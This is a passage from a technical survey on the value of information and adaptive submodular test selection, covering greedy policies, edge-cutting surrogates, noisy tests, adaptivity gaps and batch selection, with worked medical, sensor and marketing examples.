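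The theorem does not apply if two actions are tied at the start. If A and B were equally likely to be right, a test with accuracy q would be worth $1,000 × (q − 0.5), so even a slightly informative test would have some value. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes how information that will arrive later can have a similar effect. If the doctor will receive one free test result anyway, buying another is worth $41 instead of nothing, because the two results together can change the choice.

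The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs are expected to move, for instance by the expected reduction in entropy, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful experiment of each size. The value is then always concave, because choosing between experiments at random gives at least the average of their values for the average amount of information. For example, a lottery that reveals the right drug with probability 6.3%, and otherwise reveals nothing, reduces entropy on average by as much as one of the doctor's tests, but it is worth $19 instead of $0. If an adversary chooses the experiments, a small amount of information is almost always worthless. A doctor usually has to use the tests that exist, so the concavity result does not make it safe to look only one test ahead.

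### Measuring the same thing again

Repeating a noisy measurement is a common case of rising returns. In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) studied how to divide a budget of measurements among several alternatives before choosing one.

Suppose a factory can keep its present material or switch to a new one. The profit from switching is uncertain, with a normal distribution whose mean is −$1,000 and whose standard deviation is $1,000. Each measurement of this profit has a normal error with a standard deviation of $2,000. Let s be the standard deviation of the estimate that the factory will have after n measurements, as seen from the start. In thousands of dollars, s² = n/(n + 4). The measurements are then worth

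s φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is a special case of a formula that Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, take from Frazier and Powell.

| Measurement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value it adds | $1.97 | $7.79 | $8.25 | $7.11 | $5.91 | $4.91 |

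One measurement is too noisy to justify switching unless its result is extreme. The total value therefore rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again as measurements are added, forming an S-curve. If each measurement costs $5, following the one-step rule means buying none, even though five together are worth $31.04 and cost $25.

Frazier and Powell point out a paradox that follows from this. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure all equally. Suppose two new materials have the same prior and the budget allows four measurements. Measuring one material four times is worth $25.13, while measuring each twice is worth at most 2 × $9.76 = $19.52.

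Frazier and Powell prove that the value of information becomes concave once every alternative has enough measurements. More precise measurements have the same effect. However, Wang and Powell show that for any independent normal prior and noisy measurements, some sequence of results makes the expected gain of a measurement rise. This can happen when a worse-than-expected result brings the leading alternative's estimate close to its rival's.

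Greedy selection can still be a good choice when gains rise. The greedy policy for this problem, called the knowledge-gradient policy, always makes the measurement with the largest expected one-step gain. Wang and Powell note that with only two alternatives, this policy is optimal for any fixed number of measurements. The factory's mistake in the example is using the one-step gain to decide when to stop.

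### Better decisions and lower entropy

Choosing tests by how much they reduce entropy often avoids zero gain, but it does not guarantee diminishing returns either. The table compares the two objectives for the doctor's tests.

| Test | Increase in the chance of choosing correctly | Expected reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.056 bits |
| Second, averaged over the first result | 0.041 | 0.051 bits |
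| Second, if the first pointed to A | 0 | 0.040 bits |
| Second, if the first pointed to B | 0.093 | 0.065 bits |

In this example, entropy reduction has diminishing returns before the doctor sees any results, but decision value does not. Once the first test has pointed to B, under both objectives the next test gains more than the first did.

Entropy reduction is submodular for sets of tests chosen in advance if the tests are independent once the right answer Y is fixed. Krause and Guestrin (2012) prove this in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* by writing the expected reduction from a test X as H(X | observations) − H(X | Y), the uncertainty about its outcome minus the part that comes from noise. Earlier tests don't change the noise term, and on average they make the outcome of X easier to predict, so X becomes less informative. But a particular result can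 make the next outcome harder to predict, which makes the next test more informative. The chance that a test will point to B rises from 44% to 48% after one B result, which is closer to an even split.

Without independence, entropy reduction can have increasing returns even before any outcomes are seen. Krause and Guestrin use the two fair bits as their counterexample.

A second signal can reduce expected squared error more than the first. In one of Bikhchandani and Mamer's examples, a yes-or-no hypothesis has a 99% chance of being true, and each independent signal about it is right 85% of the time. The first signal reduces the expected squared error by 0.00036 and the second by 0.00133, even though entropy reduction would have diminishing returns on average for the same signals.

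If the unknown quantity and the measurement errors are normally distributed, however, each measurement reduces the expected squared error by less than the one before, whatever the results. The same is true of some other losses that treat overestimates and underestimates alike. For the new material, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57 after one, two and three measurements, in squared thousands of dollars, so the gains are 0.2, 0.13 and 0.10. The factory can therefore safely look only one measurement ahead if it just wants to estimate the profit from switching, but not if it has to decide whether to switch.

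### Looking several tests ahead

One remedy is to keep the decision value as the objective and plan further ahead. Let J(ψ; k) be the value of the best plan with at most k more tests after observations ψ. The planner compares stopping now with running each possible test e and continuing optimally:

J(ψ; k) = max{ value of deciding now, max_e ( Σ_o P(o|ψ) J(ψ ∪ {(e, o)}; k − 1) − c(e) ) }.

Here o runs over the possible outcomes of e. With k = 2, this finds the doctor's plan with a net value of $26.60.

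The computation grows quickly with k. With 50 yes-or-no tests, looking one step ahead means considering 100 combinations of test and outcome. Looking three steps ahead means considering about 940,000 sequences, and five steps about 8 billion. No fixed depth is always enough. If the right action depends on whether the number of 1s among six fair bits is even, learning any five of the bits has no value, so a planner who looks five steps ahead still finds no reason to start testing.

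Approximations can make longer plans practical to compute. *Dynamic Decision Making for Graphical Models Applied to Oil Exploration* (Martinelli, Eidsvik and Hauge, 2011) compares several for deciding where to drill next. Each well may contain oil, gas or nothing, and its result changes the odds at related sites.

A simpler method is to value tests in blocks, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest doing with labels. If the doctor commits to the tests in advance, blocks of one, two, three and four are worth $0, $41, $52 and $80. The block of two is worth more than its $20 price, so testing is worthwhile. The doctor can still run the tests one at a time and skip the second if the first points to A.

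When the tests are repetitions of one measurement, the planner only has to consider how many to run. In the factory example, the average value per measurement is highest for a block of four, at $6.28. When the tests are all different, there are many more blocks to consider. Fifty tests form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 10 billion groups of ten, and each group of ten has 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. A planner who considers only small blocks can miss a larger one that is worth buying.

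### Exact plans for chains

For some problems, an efficient algorithm can find the best plan without approximation. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) gives one for unknown quantities that form a chain, where each is directly linked only to its neighbours.

Suppose a building's heating must be set for each hour, and the best setting depends on the temperature in that hour. Each hour's temperature depends directly only on the temperature an hour earlier. A sensor's battery allows only a few readings. If the planner has readings at 9:00 and 15:00, a reading outside this period adds no information about the hours between them. The total payoff therefore splits into separate parts, one for each gap between neighbouring readings.

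To choose the readings in advance, let L_{a:b}(k) be the best total payoff for the hours between a and b when the planner has readings at both ends and can add up to k more between them. Then

L_{a:b}(k) = max{ L_{a:b}(0), max_j [ R_j − C_j + L_{a:j}(0) + L_{j:b}(k − 1) ] },

where R_j is the expected payoff in hour j if the planner reads its temperature, and C_j is the price of the reading. Here j is the first new reading after a, so there are no more readings between a and j. The algorithm starts with k = 0 and works upwards, storing the best value for each pair of ends.

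*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* proves that, with n hours and a budget of B readings, this takes about n³B/6 evaluations of a single hour's expected payoff. For 100 hours and ten readings, that is about 1.7 million evaluations, compared with 17 trillion possible sets of ten readings.

If the planner can react to each result, the algorithm also has to store the best value for each combination of readings at the two ends. After each new reading, it divides the remaining budget between the two sides, and the division can depend on the result. For 20 two-valued quantities and a budget of five, it stores at most 5,544 values. Planning without the chain structure would have to consider about 584,000 possible states of the observations. The same method can choose which parts of a sequence an expert should label, if the labels form a chain.

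Neither of the first two examples in this section is a chain. The two bits are linked through the question of whether they agree, and all the doctor's tests depend directly on the same hidden answer. Krause and Guestrin prove that for models like the doctor's, even computing the decision value of a given set of tests is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The doctor's problem is easy only because the tests are equally accurate, so counting how many point to each drug is enough.

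Choosing the best k observations is harder still for polytrees, which are networks of dependent quantities that have no loops even when the direction of the links is ignored. Krause and Guestrin prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, it is as hard as searching a huge number of options when checking each one requires solving a counting problem. Scheduling several sensors whose readings depend on one another is similarly difficult, so Krause and Guestrin use the single-chain algorithm to find an approximate schedule.

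## Surrogate objectives for noisy tests and for decisions

The value of a decision can rise as results come in, so the guarantees for greedy selection do not cover it. A planner can keep the greedy policy but have it maximize a surrogate objective, which is an adaptive submodular function that reaches its maximum only when the observations have determined the right answer or action. The guarantees then limit how much testing the policy needs to determine that answer or action.

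*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) proposed a surrogate of this type. It groups the possible realizations by answer or action and rewards tests for separating realizations in different groups. The policy stops when all the remaining realizations belong to one group, even if more than one remains.

### Cutting links between groups

A link joins every two realizations in different groups, and its weight is the product of their prior probabilities. A test cuts a link when its outcome rules out at least one of the two realizations. The objective is the total weight of the links cut so far, and Golovin and colleagues call the greedy policy for this objective equivalence-class edge cutting. They adapted the links from Dasgupta's earlier work, where links joined arbitrary pairs of hypotheses.

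Suppose four realizations are equally likely, with 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. There are four links (1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4), each with a weight of 1/16. Two tests are available:

- Test A separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Either outcome cuts all four links, so the expected gain is 4/16.
- Test B separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Either outcome leaves one link uncut, so the expected gain is 3/16.

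Generalized binary search rates the tests equally, because each rules out half the probability. Edge cutting prefers test A, which settles the question immediately.

The score of 3/16 for test B is useful when test A is not available. In the earlier diagnosis that depends on whether two fair bits agree, the realizations 00 and 11 form one group, and 01 and 10 form the other. Reading the first bit is the same as running test B and cuts three of the four links. Reading the second bit cuts the last one. The expected gain therefore falls from 3/16 for the first bit to 1/16 for the second, whereas the decision value of a bit rises from $0 to $500.

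The policy can compute the total weight of the uncut links without listing them. If s_i is the total prior probability of the survivors in group i, that weight is ((Σ s_i)² − Σ s_i²)/2. For 10,000 realizations, the policy adds up 10,000 probabilities instead of checking up to 50 million pairs. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) builds on the same objective to choose labels for neural networks.

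### Why the gains cannot rise

Golovin and colleagues proved that the objective is adaptive submodular by showing that a test's expected gain never falls when a realization becomes more probable. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

1. A test always cuts a link between two realizations that predict different outcomes, because at least one of them must be wrong. If both predict outcome c, the test cuts their link only when the outcome is something else, which has probability 1 − P(c).
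2. Let w_c be the total weight of the uncut links whose two ends both predict c. The expected gain is the weight of the links between different predictions, plus the sum of w_c(1 − P(c)) over all outcomes c.
3. Further observations only remove realizations. It is therefore enough to show that adding a small probability ε to a realization in group k that predicts c cannot lower the expected gain.
4. The added probability makes this realization's links heavier. Let S be the total prior probability of the survivors outside group k that also predict c. Their links with this realization add εS(1 − P(c)) to the expected gain, and its links with other survivors can only add more.
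5. The only loss comes from outcome c becoming more likely, which makes the test less likely to cut the links in w_c. If s is the total prior probability of all survivors, the loss is εw_c(1 − P(c))/s.
6. Every link has at least one end outside group k, so w_c is at most S × s. The loss in step 5 is therefore no larger than the addition in step 4.

As with the objective for version spaces, the weights have to use prior probabilities, because rescaling after each test would increase the weights of the remaining links.

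### Noise that repetition does not remove

If a test gives an independent result each time, a planner can repeat it and take the majority result. For a test that is right 80% of the time, the majority of five results is right 94% of the time. Repeating a test does not remove persistent noise. For example, a patient with an unusual form of a disease may test negative however often the doctor repeats the test.

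Golovin and colleagues handle persistent noise by treating every possible pattern of outcomes as its own realization. Suppose flu normally makes three tests positive, a cold makes all three negative, and exactly one result will be wrong. Flu can then produce the patterns 011, 101 and 110, and a cold can produce 100, 010 and 001. If the two diseases are equally likely, and so are the three errors, each pattern has probability 1/6. The patterns of each disease form one group. Given the pattern, every outcome is certain, so the reformulated problem has no noise. The errors do not have to be independent, since a laboratory mistake that spoils several results at once produces another pattern, which can be included in the same way.

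In general, however, two hypotheses can produce the same pattern. If two results could be wrong at once, the pattern 100 could come from either flu or a cold, and even running every test would leave some doubt. In that case, Golovin and colleagues group the patterns by the decision that would be best after seeing all the outcomes. The policy stops when the remaining tests can no longer change that decision.

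This finds the plan that the one-step rule missed in the two-drug example, where drug A is right with probability 0.7 and each test is 65% accurate. With two tests available, drug B is best only when both point to it. Edge cutting therefore runs one test and stops if it points to A, because A is then best whatever the other test shows. Otherwise, it runs the other test. The expected gain in link weight is 0.146 for the first test and 0.048 for the second.

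Edge cutting has no rule for deciding whether a test is worth its price. Suppose the doctor has ten such tests at $30 each. Drug B is best only if at least six point to it, so the policy continues until six tests point to B or five point to A. On average, this takes 7.7 tests and costs $230, although the results are worth only $159. A planner who can put a dollar value on mistakes still has to compare the total cost with the total benefit.

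### What the corrected cost bound gives

Golovin and colleagues claimed that the average cost of edge cutting is at most 1 + 2 ln(1/p_min) times that of the best policy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely realization. The factor of 2 appears because an edge's weight can be as small as p_min². The claim relies on the 2010 covering bound, which later proved wrong.

The theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues applies here because the amount of weight cut depends only on the observed outcomes, never falls, and reaches the same total whenever all tests are complete. It gives a factor of 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), four times the original. For 1,000 equally likely realizations, the factor rises from 14.8 to 59.3, which is a weaker guarantee. The squared bound that Golovin and Krause proved in 2017 would give 219.

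*Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) uses a different objective for the same problem. This objective is the fraction of realizations outside the true one's group that the tests have ruled out. Its smallest possible increase depends on the number of realizations, not on their probabilities, so a very unlikely realization cannot make that increase tiny.

### Problems that defeat other greedy rules

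Generalized binary search can use many more tests than necessary when the goal is only to find the right group. Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely conditions, and only condition 100 requires surgery. Test i shows whether the patient has condition i, so test 100 alone shows whether the patient needs surgery. But every test separates one condition from the other 99, so generalized binary search rates all the tests equally and may try test 100 last, in which case it needs about 50 tests on average. Edge cutting picks test 100 first because it cuts all 99 links between condition 100 and the others, while any other test cuts about two on average.

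Information gain about the group avoids this mistake but fails on other problems. Suppose a machine has one of 1,024 equally likely faults, each of which comes in two versions, 0 and 1. The engineer needs to know the fault but not the version. Each fault has a ten-bit code, and the following tests are available:

- One test reveals the version.
- Ten tests each reveal whether one bit of the code equals the version.
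- Another 1,024 tests each check for one particular fault.

The first 11 tests together always identify the fault, but none of them changes the probability of any fault when run alone, so each has zero information gain and zero value of information. Choosing tests by either measure therefore leads to checking for one fault at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average. Edge cutting finds the fault in 11 tests because it gives the first 11 a much higher score. At the start, each of them cuts 75% of the total link weight, while a check for a single fault cuts about 0.3%.

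Golovin and colleagues prove that the same problem makes every greedy rule fail if the rule is based only on how a test might change the probabilities of the groups. To do better, a rule must also account for the separate realizations inside each group.

### An experiment on risky choices

If any of 20 yes-or-no results might be wrong, each hypothesis has about a million possible noise patterns. Golovin and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with an approximation called EffECXtive, which picks the test with the largest expected increase in Σ P(h_i|ψ)², the sum of the squared probabilities of the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, this is the same as reducing p(1 − p), the measure of risk in selective supervision. EffECXtive uses only the hypotheses' probabilities, so it also fails on the problem with 1,024 faults, and the guarantee for edge cutting does not carry over to it.

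The experiment tested which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. In the simplest, people maximize expected value. In prospect theory, they give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. In the third theory, they score a gamble by its mean, standard deviation and skewness, and in the fourth, they have constant relative risk aversion. Each test offered the person a choice between two lotteries with payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10 in different proportions.

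Each of 1,000 simulations drew a true theory and generated noisy choices from it, with mistakes more likely when the theory rated the two lotteries similarly. When the theories' parameters were known, EffECXtive identified the true theory most accurately, followed by information gain and then random selection. Generalized binary search, the value of information, and picking the test with the least predictable answer all did worse than random selection. In 500 further simulations where the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

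The researchers then gave each of 11 people 30 tests, which EffECXtive chose in real time, and paid each person according to one of their choices. Expected value best fitted the choices of seven people, prospect theory those of two, and each of the other theories those of one. Golovin and colleagues caution that testing the theories themselves would take a larger sample. The results support EffECXtive as a practical rule, but the experiment did not test edge cutting directly.

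### When several actions would do

Edge cutting assumes that each realization calls for exactly one action. Often several actions are suitable, and links between pairs of realizations may then miss a conflict. Suppose drug A treats conditions 1 and 2, drug B treats 2 and 3, and drug C treats 1 and 3. Any two conditions share a drug, so no pair needs a link, even though no drug treats all three.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, call the set of realizations for which an action works its decision region. The policy can stop when a single region contains all the remaining realizations. Their method, hyperedge cutting, links every k realizations that no single region contains, and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. A link may repeat a realization, so the links also cover smaller sets without a common action.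 It is enough for k to be one more than the largest number of regions that any realization belongs to. In the drug example k is 3, and a test that rules out any one condition settles the choice.

Javdani and colleagues prove that this objective is adaptive submodular. Their original cost factor was 1 + k ln(1/p_min), and the corrected theorem multiplies it by four. In practice, the main difficulty is computing the objective, because the number of possible links grows exponentially with k. Their algorithm uses a short recurrence to compute the total weight of all sets of size k, then subtracts the weight of the sets that fit inside a region. This is much faster when few regions overlap, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

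They tested it on a simulated search through 1,682 movies. The program showed pairs of movies, and a simulated user picked the one more similar to a hidden target. Ratings from 943 real users determined which movies were similar. The search ended when one region, a cluster of similar movies, contained every remaining candidate. The table gives the average number of questions. All four rules used this stopping condition, and pairwise edge cutting assigned each movie at random to one of the regions that contained it.

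| Rule | 8 regions, each movie in 2 | 12 regions, each movie in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Pairwise edge cutting | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalized binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

With 12 regions, the running time was 0.026 seconds when each movie was in one region, 2.5 seconds when each was in three, and up to two minutes when each was in four. The guarantee is of little use here, because the corrected factor is 153 for 1,682 equally likely movies in four regions each.

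In another simulation, a robot had to locate a microwave oven by touch before pressing its button. Choosing touches by their value of information worked about as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. Looking only one test ahead does little harm when the best plan is that short.

### One set of links for each action

Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, avoid large links by building a separate edge-cutting problem for each action. In the problem for action i, one group contains all the realizations for which i works. The remaining realizations form smaller groups according to which actions work for them. Once the tests have cut every link in any one of these problems, some action works for all the survivors. If f_i is the fraction of link weight cut in problem i, the combined objective is

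f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

The combined objective reaches 1 exactly when at least one f_i does. In the drug example, suppose a test rules out condition 3. This cuts every link in the problem for drug A, because each of those links joins condition 3 to condition 1 or 2. The policy can then stop, even though the problems for drugs B and C still contain a link between conditions 1 and 2. Chen, Javdani and colleagues prove that the combined objective is adaptive submodular. This does not follow from the adaptive submodularity of each f_i alone, because combining other adaptive submodular functions in the same way can give one that lacks this property.

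The original cost factor was 1 + 2m ln(1/p_min) for m actions, and the correction again multiplies it by four. Actions whose regions do not overlap can share one problem, which replaces m with the number of problems needed. If each movie is in four regions, at least four problems are needed, so the corrected factor for 1,682 equally likely movies is at least 242. The guarantee is weaker than for hyperedge cutting, but the computing time grows only linearly with the number of problems and the number of realizations. When each movie was in five regions, hyperedge cutting could not choose even one test within an hour, while the new method remained practical and needed fewer questions than the other rules.

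The method can also accept actions slightly worse than the best. An action's region then contains every pattern of outcomes for which the action's expected value is within ε of the best action's. In the two-test example, even when both tests point to B, prescribing A is only $193 worse on average. A doctor willing to accept a loss of $200 in that case would prescribe A without testing.

In one experiment, Chen, Javdani and colleagues used a real conservation problem, for which an expert panel had proposed eight explanations for a whooping crane population's poor breeding and seven strategies for managing the population. They allowed at most one wrong test result, which gave 37 noisy patterns in total. Their new method and hyperedge cutting needed about the same number of tests to choose a strategy, and both needed clearly fewer than the value-of-information method.

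### When information gain is enough

Despite the failures above, information gain is still commonly used to decide what to measure next. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) contrasts it with reinforcement learning, which could in theory find the best policy but is hard to train.

When tests are exact and the goal is to find the true hypothesis, greedy information gain picks the same yes-or-no tests as generalized binary search and has the same guarantees. When tests are noisy, the results of different tests should be independent once the right answer Y is fixed. The problem with 1,024 faults violates this requirement because the unknown version of the fault affects 11 tests.

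As in the doctor's problem, independence alone does not make entropy reduction adaptive submodular. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) identify problems with persistent noise in which the greedy policy still obtains close to the most information possible. Their bound depends on a separability condition, which limits how much the noise can blur the outcomes. In some of their examples, the greedy policy fails to pick informative tests when this condition does not hold.

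That result concerns the information gained from a fixed number of tests. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the number of tests needed to predict Y. It assumes that, until the policy stops, there is always a yes-or-no test whose chance of a "yes" is within δ of one half. If the tests are exact, the greedy policy needs at most H(Y)/h(½ + δ) tests on average, where H(Y) is the entropy of Y in bits and h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. This is because each test gives at least h(½ + δ) bits on average, and only H(Y) bits are needed in total.

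No policy can use fewer than H(Y) exact yes-or-no tests on average, so the bound also limits how far the greedy policy can be from the best one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that δ was 0.22 on a collection of bird images, which puts the greedy policy within 17% of this minimum. On a collection of animal images δ was 0.17, which puts it within 9%. These guarantees are far tighter than the logarithmic factors, but one has to check the assumption for each set of tests.

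If noise flips each answer with probability α, a test gives only h(½ + δ) − h(α) bits, and the bound becomes H(Y)/(h(½ + δ) − h(α)). With δ = 0.22 and 5% noise, this is 1.76 × H(Y). With 28% noise, the denominator is zero and there is no finite bound, because the true answer to a test with a 28% chance of "yes" could already be known to be "no", with every "yes" an error.

### Correlated tests with noisy outcomes

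Medical tests are often independent given the patient's condition but not given the best treatment, since several conditions can have the same best treatment. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) adapts edge cutting to this case without listing every noise pattern.

A noisy outcome rarely rules out a condition, so it reduces the weight of links instead of cutting them. The obvious method, multiplying the weight of each condition by the probability that it would produce the observed outcome, gives credit to tests that provide no information. Suppose conditions 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only condition 3 needs a different treatment. The links from condition 3 to conditions 1 and 2 then weigh 0.08 and 0.16. A coin flip halves the weight of every condition and so reduces the total link weight by three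 quarters, or 0.18. An exact test for condition 1 reduces it by only 0.112 on average, so the policy would choose the coin flip over the exact test.

Chen, Hassani and Krause correct this with a ratio λ, the probability of the observed outcome under a condition divided by the probability of that condition's most likely outcome. A condition keeps its full weight (λ = 1) if it predicts the observed outcome. If the test is wrong 10% of the time, a condition that predicts the other outcome has λ = 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. For each outcome, every link's weight is multiplied by the largest λ² of any condition minus the product of the λs at the link's two ends. The score is the sum of these values over all links, and the policy picks the test with the largest average score. A coin flip has λ = 1 for every condition, so it scores 0, while the exact test still scores 0.112.

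Their guarantee covers yes-or-no tests whose error rates do not depend on the patient's condition. Suppose the best policy needs at most k tests to reach an error probability somewhat below δ, and there are n conditions. The new policy then reaches an error probability below δ with at most a constant times

k/(1 − 2ε)² × (log(kn/δ) × log(n/δ))²

tests, where ε is the error rate of the noisiest test. Raising ε from 10% to 40% makes the bound 16 times as large. The logarithms are a bigger problem. For k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, their product squared is about 14,600, so the theorem describes how the cost grows but gives no practical limit on it.

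The policy did much better than that in simulations. In a movie-preference task with 20 possible answers and 1,000 random trials, it made fewer errors than information gain, the value of information and the method that rewards pure noise. When the simulated answers contained almost no noise, about 12 questions eliminated errors. But in a test with six theories of risky choice and about 16,000 pairs of lotteries, it did no better than the method that rewards pure noise.

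## Batches and the worth of waiting for results

So far, every policy has waited for each result before choosing the next test, which can be slow. A laboratory may need a day to process samples whether it receives one or fifty, and annotators on a crowdsourcing platform usually label many examples at a time. A planner can save time by ordering several tests at once, but then cannot use the result of one to choose the others.

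### The adaptivity gap

The adaptivity gap measures how much the planner loses by not reacting to results at all. With a fixed budget, it is the value of the best policy divided by the value of the best selection fixed in advance. With a goal to reach, it is the lowest cost of any fixed selection that always reaches the goal, divided by the expected cost of the best policy. The gap for a class of problems is the largest ratio in the class. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, credit the formal definition to a 2004 paper by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák.

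In the twelve-room building with two unreliable sensors, the best policy covers 6.25 rooms on average. The best fixed pair, X and Y, covers 6, so the ratio is only 1.04. The greedy policy covers 5.75 rooms even though it sees the first result, so choosing the right sensors matters more here than waiting.

For thresholds on a line, the gap is much larger. With 1,023 messages, binary search finds the cut-off with ten labels. A fixed selection needs all 1,023, because leaving out any message makes it impossible to distinguish the cut-offs just below and just above it. For n messages, the adaptive search needs about log₂ n labels and the fixed selection needs n.

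In the same example, the gap between fixed and adaptive selection is small if the budget is ten labels and the objective is the total probability of the eliminated cut-offs. Ten evenly spaced labels divide the cut-offs into 11 groups of about 93 and eliminate 91% of the probability on average, compared with 99.9% for binary search. A fixed selection is good at eliminating most of the wrong answers but very inefficient at eliminating the last few.

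### Independent outcomes and a fixed budget

When outcomes are independent, a fixed selection always does fairly well with a fixed budget. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that the adaptivity gap is then exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so the best fixed set keeps at least 63% of the best policy's value. They also assumed that a higher outcome never lowers the value, which *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) describes as a stronger definition of monotonicity. For a budget of k tests, the main argument goes as follows:

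1. Let y_e be the probability that the best policy runs test e at some point. These probabilities add up to at most k.
2. The policy decides whether to run e before seeing its outcome, and the other outcomes give no information about it. The policy therefore sees test e with outcome o with probability y_e × P(o).
3. Now select each test independently with probability y_e and ignore all results. Every pair of a test and an outcome appears with the same probability as before, but the combinations differ. For a monotone submodular function, selecting elements independently keeps at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the average value of any other method that selects each element with the same probability.
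4. Finally, convert the random selection into a fixed set of at most k tests. Submodularity makes it possible to do this without lowering the average value.

Suppose a company wants to sell a product to 1,000 potential customers and can hire 100 recruiters. Each recruiter contacts 100 customers and persuades each of them to buy with probability 1/10, and there is a recruiter for every possible group of 100. If the company sees each recruiter's results before hiring the next, it can always pick one whose contacts have not yet bought the product, until fewer than 100 such customers remain. It ends up with about 960 buyers. If it hires all 100 recruiters in advance, it does best to spread the contacts evenly. Each customer then hears from ten recruiters and buys with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, for an average of 651 buyers. Waiting for results therefore produces almost 1.5 times as many buyers, and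 this ratio approaches 1.58 in larger versions of the example.

### Building a batch without seeing its results

Between these extremes, a planner can order tests in batches and look at the results after each batch. Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, studied a greedy method for this. With batches of r tests, it works as follows:

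1. Start the batch with the test that has the largest expected gain, given the results of all earlier batches.
2. For each remaining test, average its expected gain over all possible outcomes of the tests already in the batch. Add the test with the largest average.
3. Repeat step 2 until the batch contains r tests.
4. Run the whole batch, update the probabilities and start the next one.

Step 2 stops the batch from filling up with near-duplicates. With 1,024 cut-offs, the three messages with the largest individual gains are numbers 511, 512 and 513. Labelling all three would usually leave 511 cut-offs, hardly better than labelling one. The batch method picks message 512 first. Message 511 would then add almost nothing, so the method picks messages 256 and 768 instead. These three labels leave 256 cut-offs, as many as two labels chosen one at a time.

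Chen and Krause proved that the method is competitive with the best policy that also has to use batches. They report that in some cases it is competitive even with a fully sequential policy. In their experiments, it outperformed existing methods on batch active learning tasks. They also tested it on choosing whom to give a product to over several stages of a marketing campaign.

The guarantee needs a stronger condition than Chen and Krause assumed. Fujii (2020), in *Approximate Submodularity in Machine Learning*, gives a counterexample to a key lemma in their proof. Suppose three tests, a, b and c, are all positive or all negative, with equal probability. Test a adds nothing to the value. If the outcomes are positive, b and c add 1 each. If they are negative, b and c add 1 in total, whether the planner runs one or both. No single test's expected gain ever rises, but the expected gain from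 running b and c together rises from 1.5 to 2 if a turns out to be positive.

A batch acts like a single large test, so the guarantee requires that no batch's expected gain rise as results come in. Fujii calls this condition set-adaptive submodularity and proves that it holds for generalized binary search, edge cutting, independent outcomes and fully observed cascades. The analysis also covers other limits on a batch, such as a maximum total labelling time.

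In Fujii's analysis, if each realization's value is also monotone and submodular, choosing a batch is an ordinary submodular problem, so greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the best batch's expected gain. The theorem for approximately greedy policies then applies with α = 1/0.632, or about 1.58. It guarantees 1 − e^(−0.632), or about 47%, of the value of the best policy with the same number and size of batches, though the best sequential policy may be worth far more.

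### Deciding when to stop and look

A fixed batch size can make the planner wait when the results hardly matter and continue blindly when they matter a lot. In *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni let the batch size vary. Their policy keeps adding tests to the batch in the same greedy way, but after each addition it compares two numbers:

- the expected gain of the best next test if the planner has to choose it now, without seeing the pending results
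- the average expected gain of the best next test if the planner can see those results first.

If Ψ stands for the observations the planner will have once the pending results arrive, the ratio of the two numbers is

max_e 𝔼[Δ(e|Ψ)] / 𝔼[max_e Δ(e|Ψ)].

The ratio is never above 1. The policy keeps adding tests to the batch until the ratio falls below 1 − ε, then runs the batch and looks at the results.

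In the twelve-room building, the greedy policy picks sensor Z first. Without knowing whether Z works, the engineer can expect X to add 2.25 rooms and Y to add 2. Once the engineer has checked Z, X is the best choice if Z works, with a gain of 1.5, and is tied for best if Z fails, with a gain of 3. The average is again 2.25, so the ratio is 1 and the engineer can install Z and X at once. With the 1,024 cut-offs, the best second label has an expected gain of 0.125 before the first result arrives and 0.25 afterwards. The ratio is 1/2, so the policy waits for each result before choosing the next label unless ε is at least 1/2.

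For any adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular objective, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that this policy obtains at least a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best sequential policy's value. They also prove that the number of rounds only has to grow like log n × log k, for n tests and a budget of k, if the guarantee drops to 1 − 1/e − 3ε. The reason is as follows:

1. Suppose the policy stops to look. The ratio is then below 1 − ε, so no test has an average expected gain above 1 − ε times the current maximum. Each test therefore has at least an ε/2 chance that the results will push its gain below 1 − ε/2 times that maximum.
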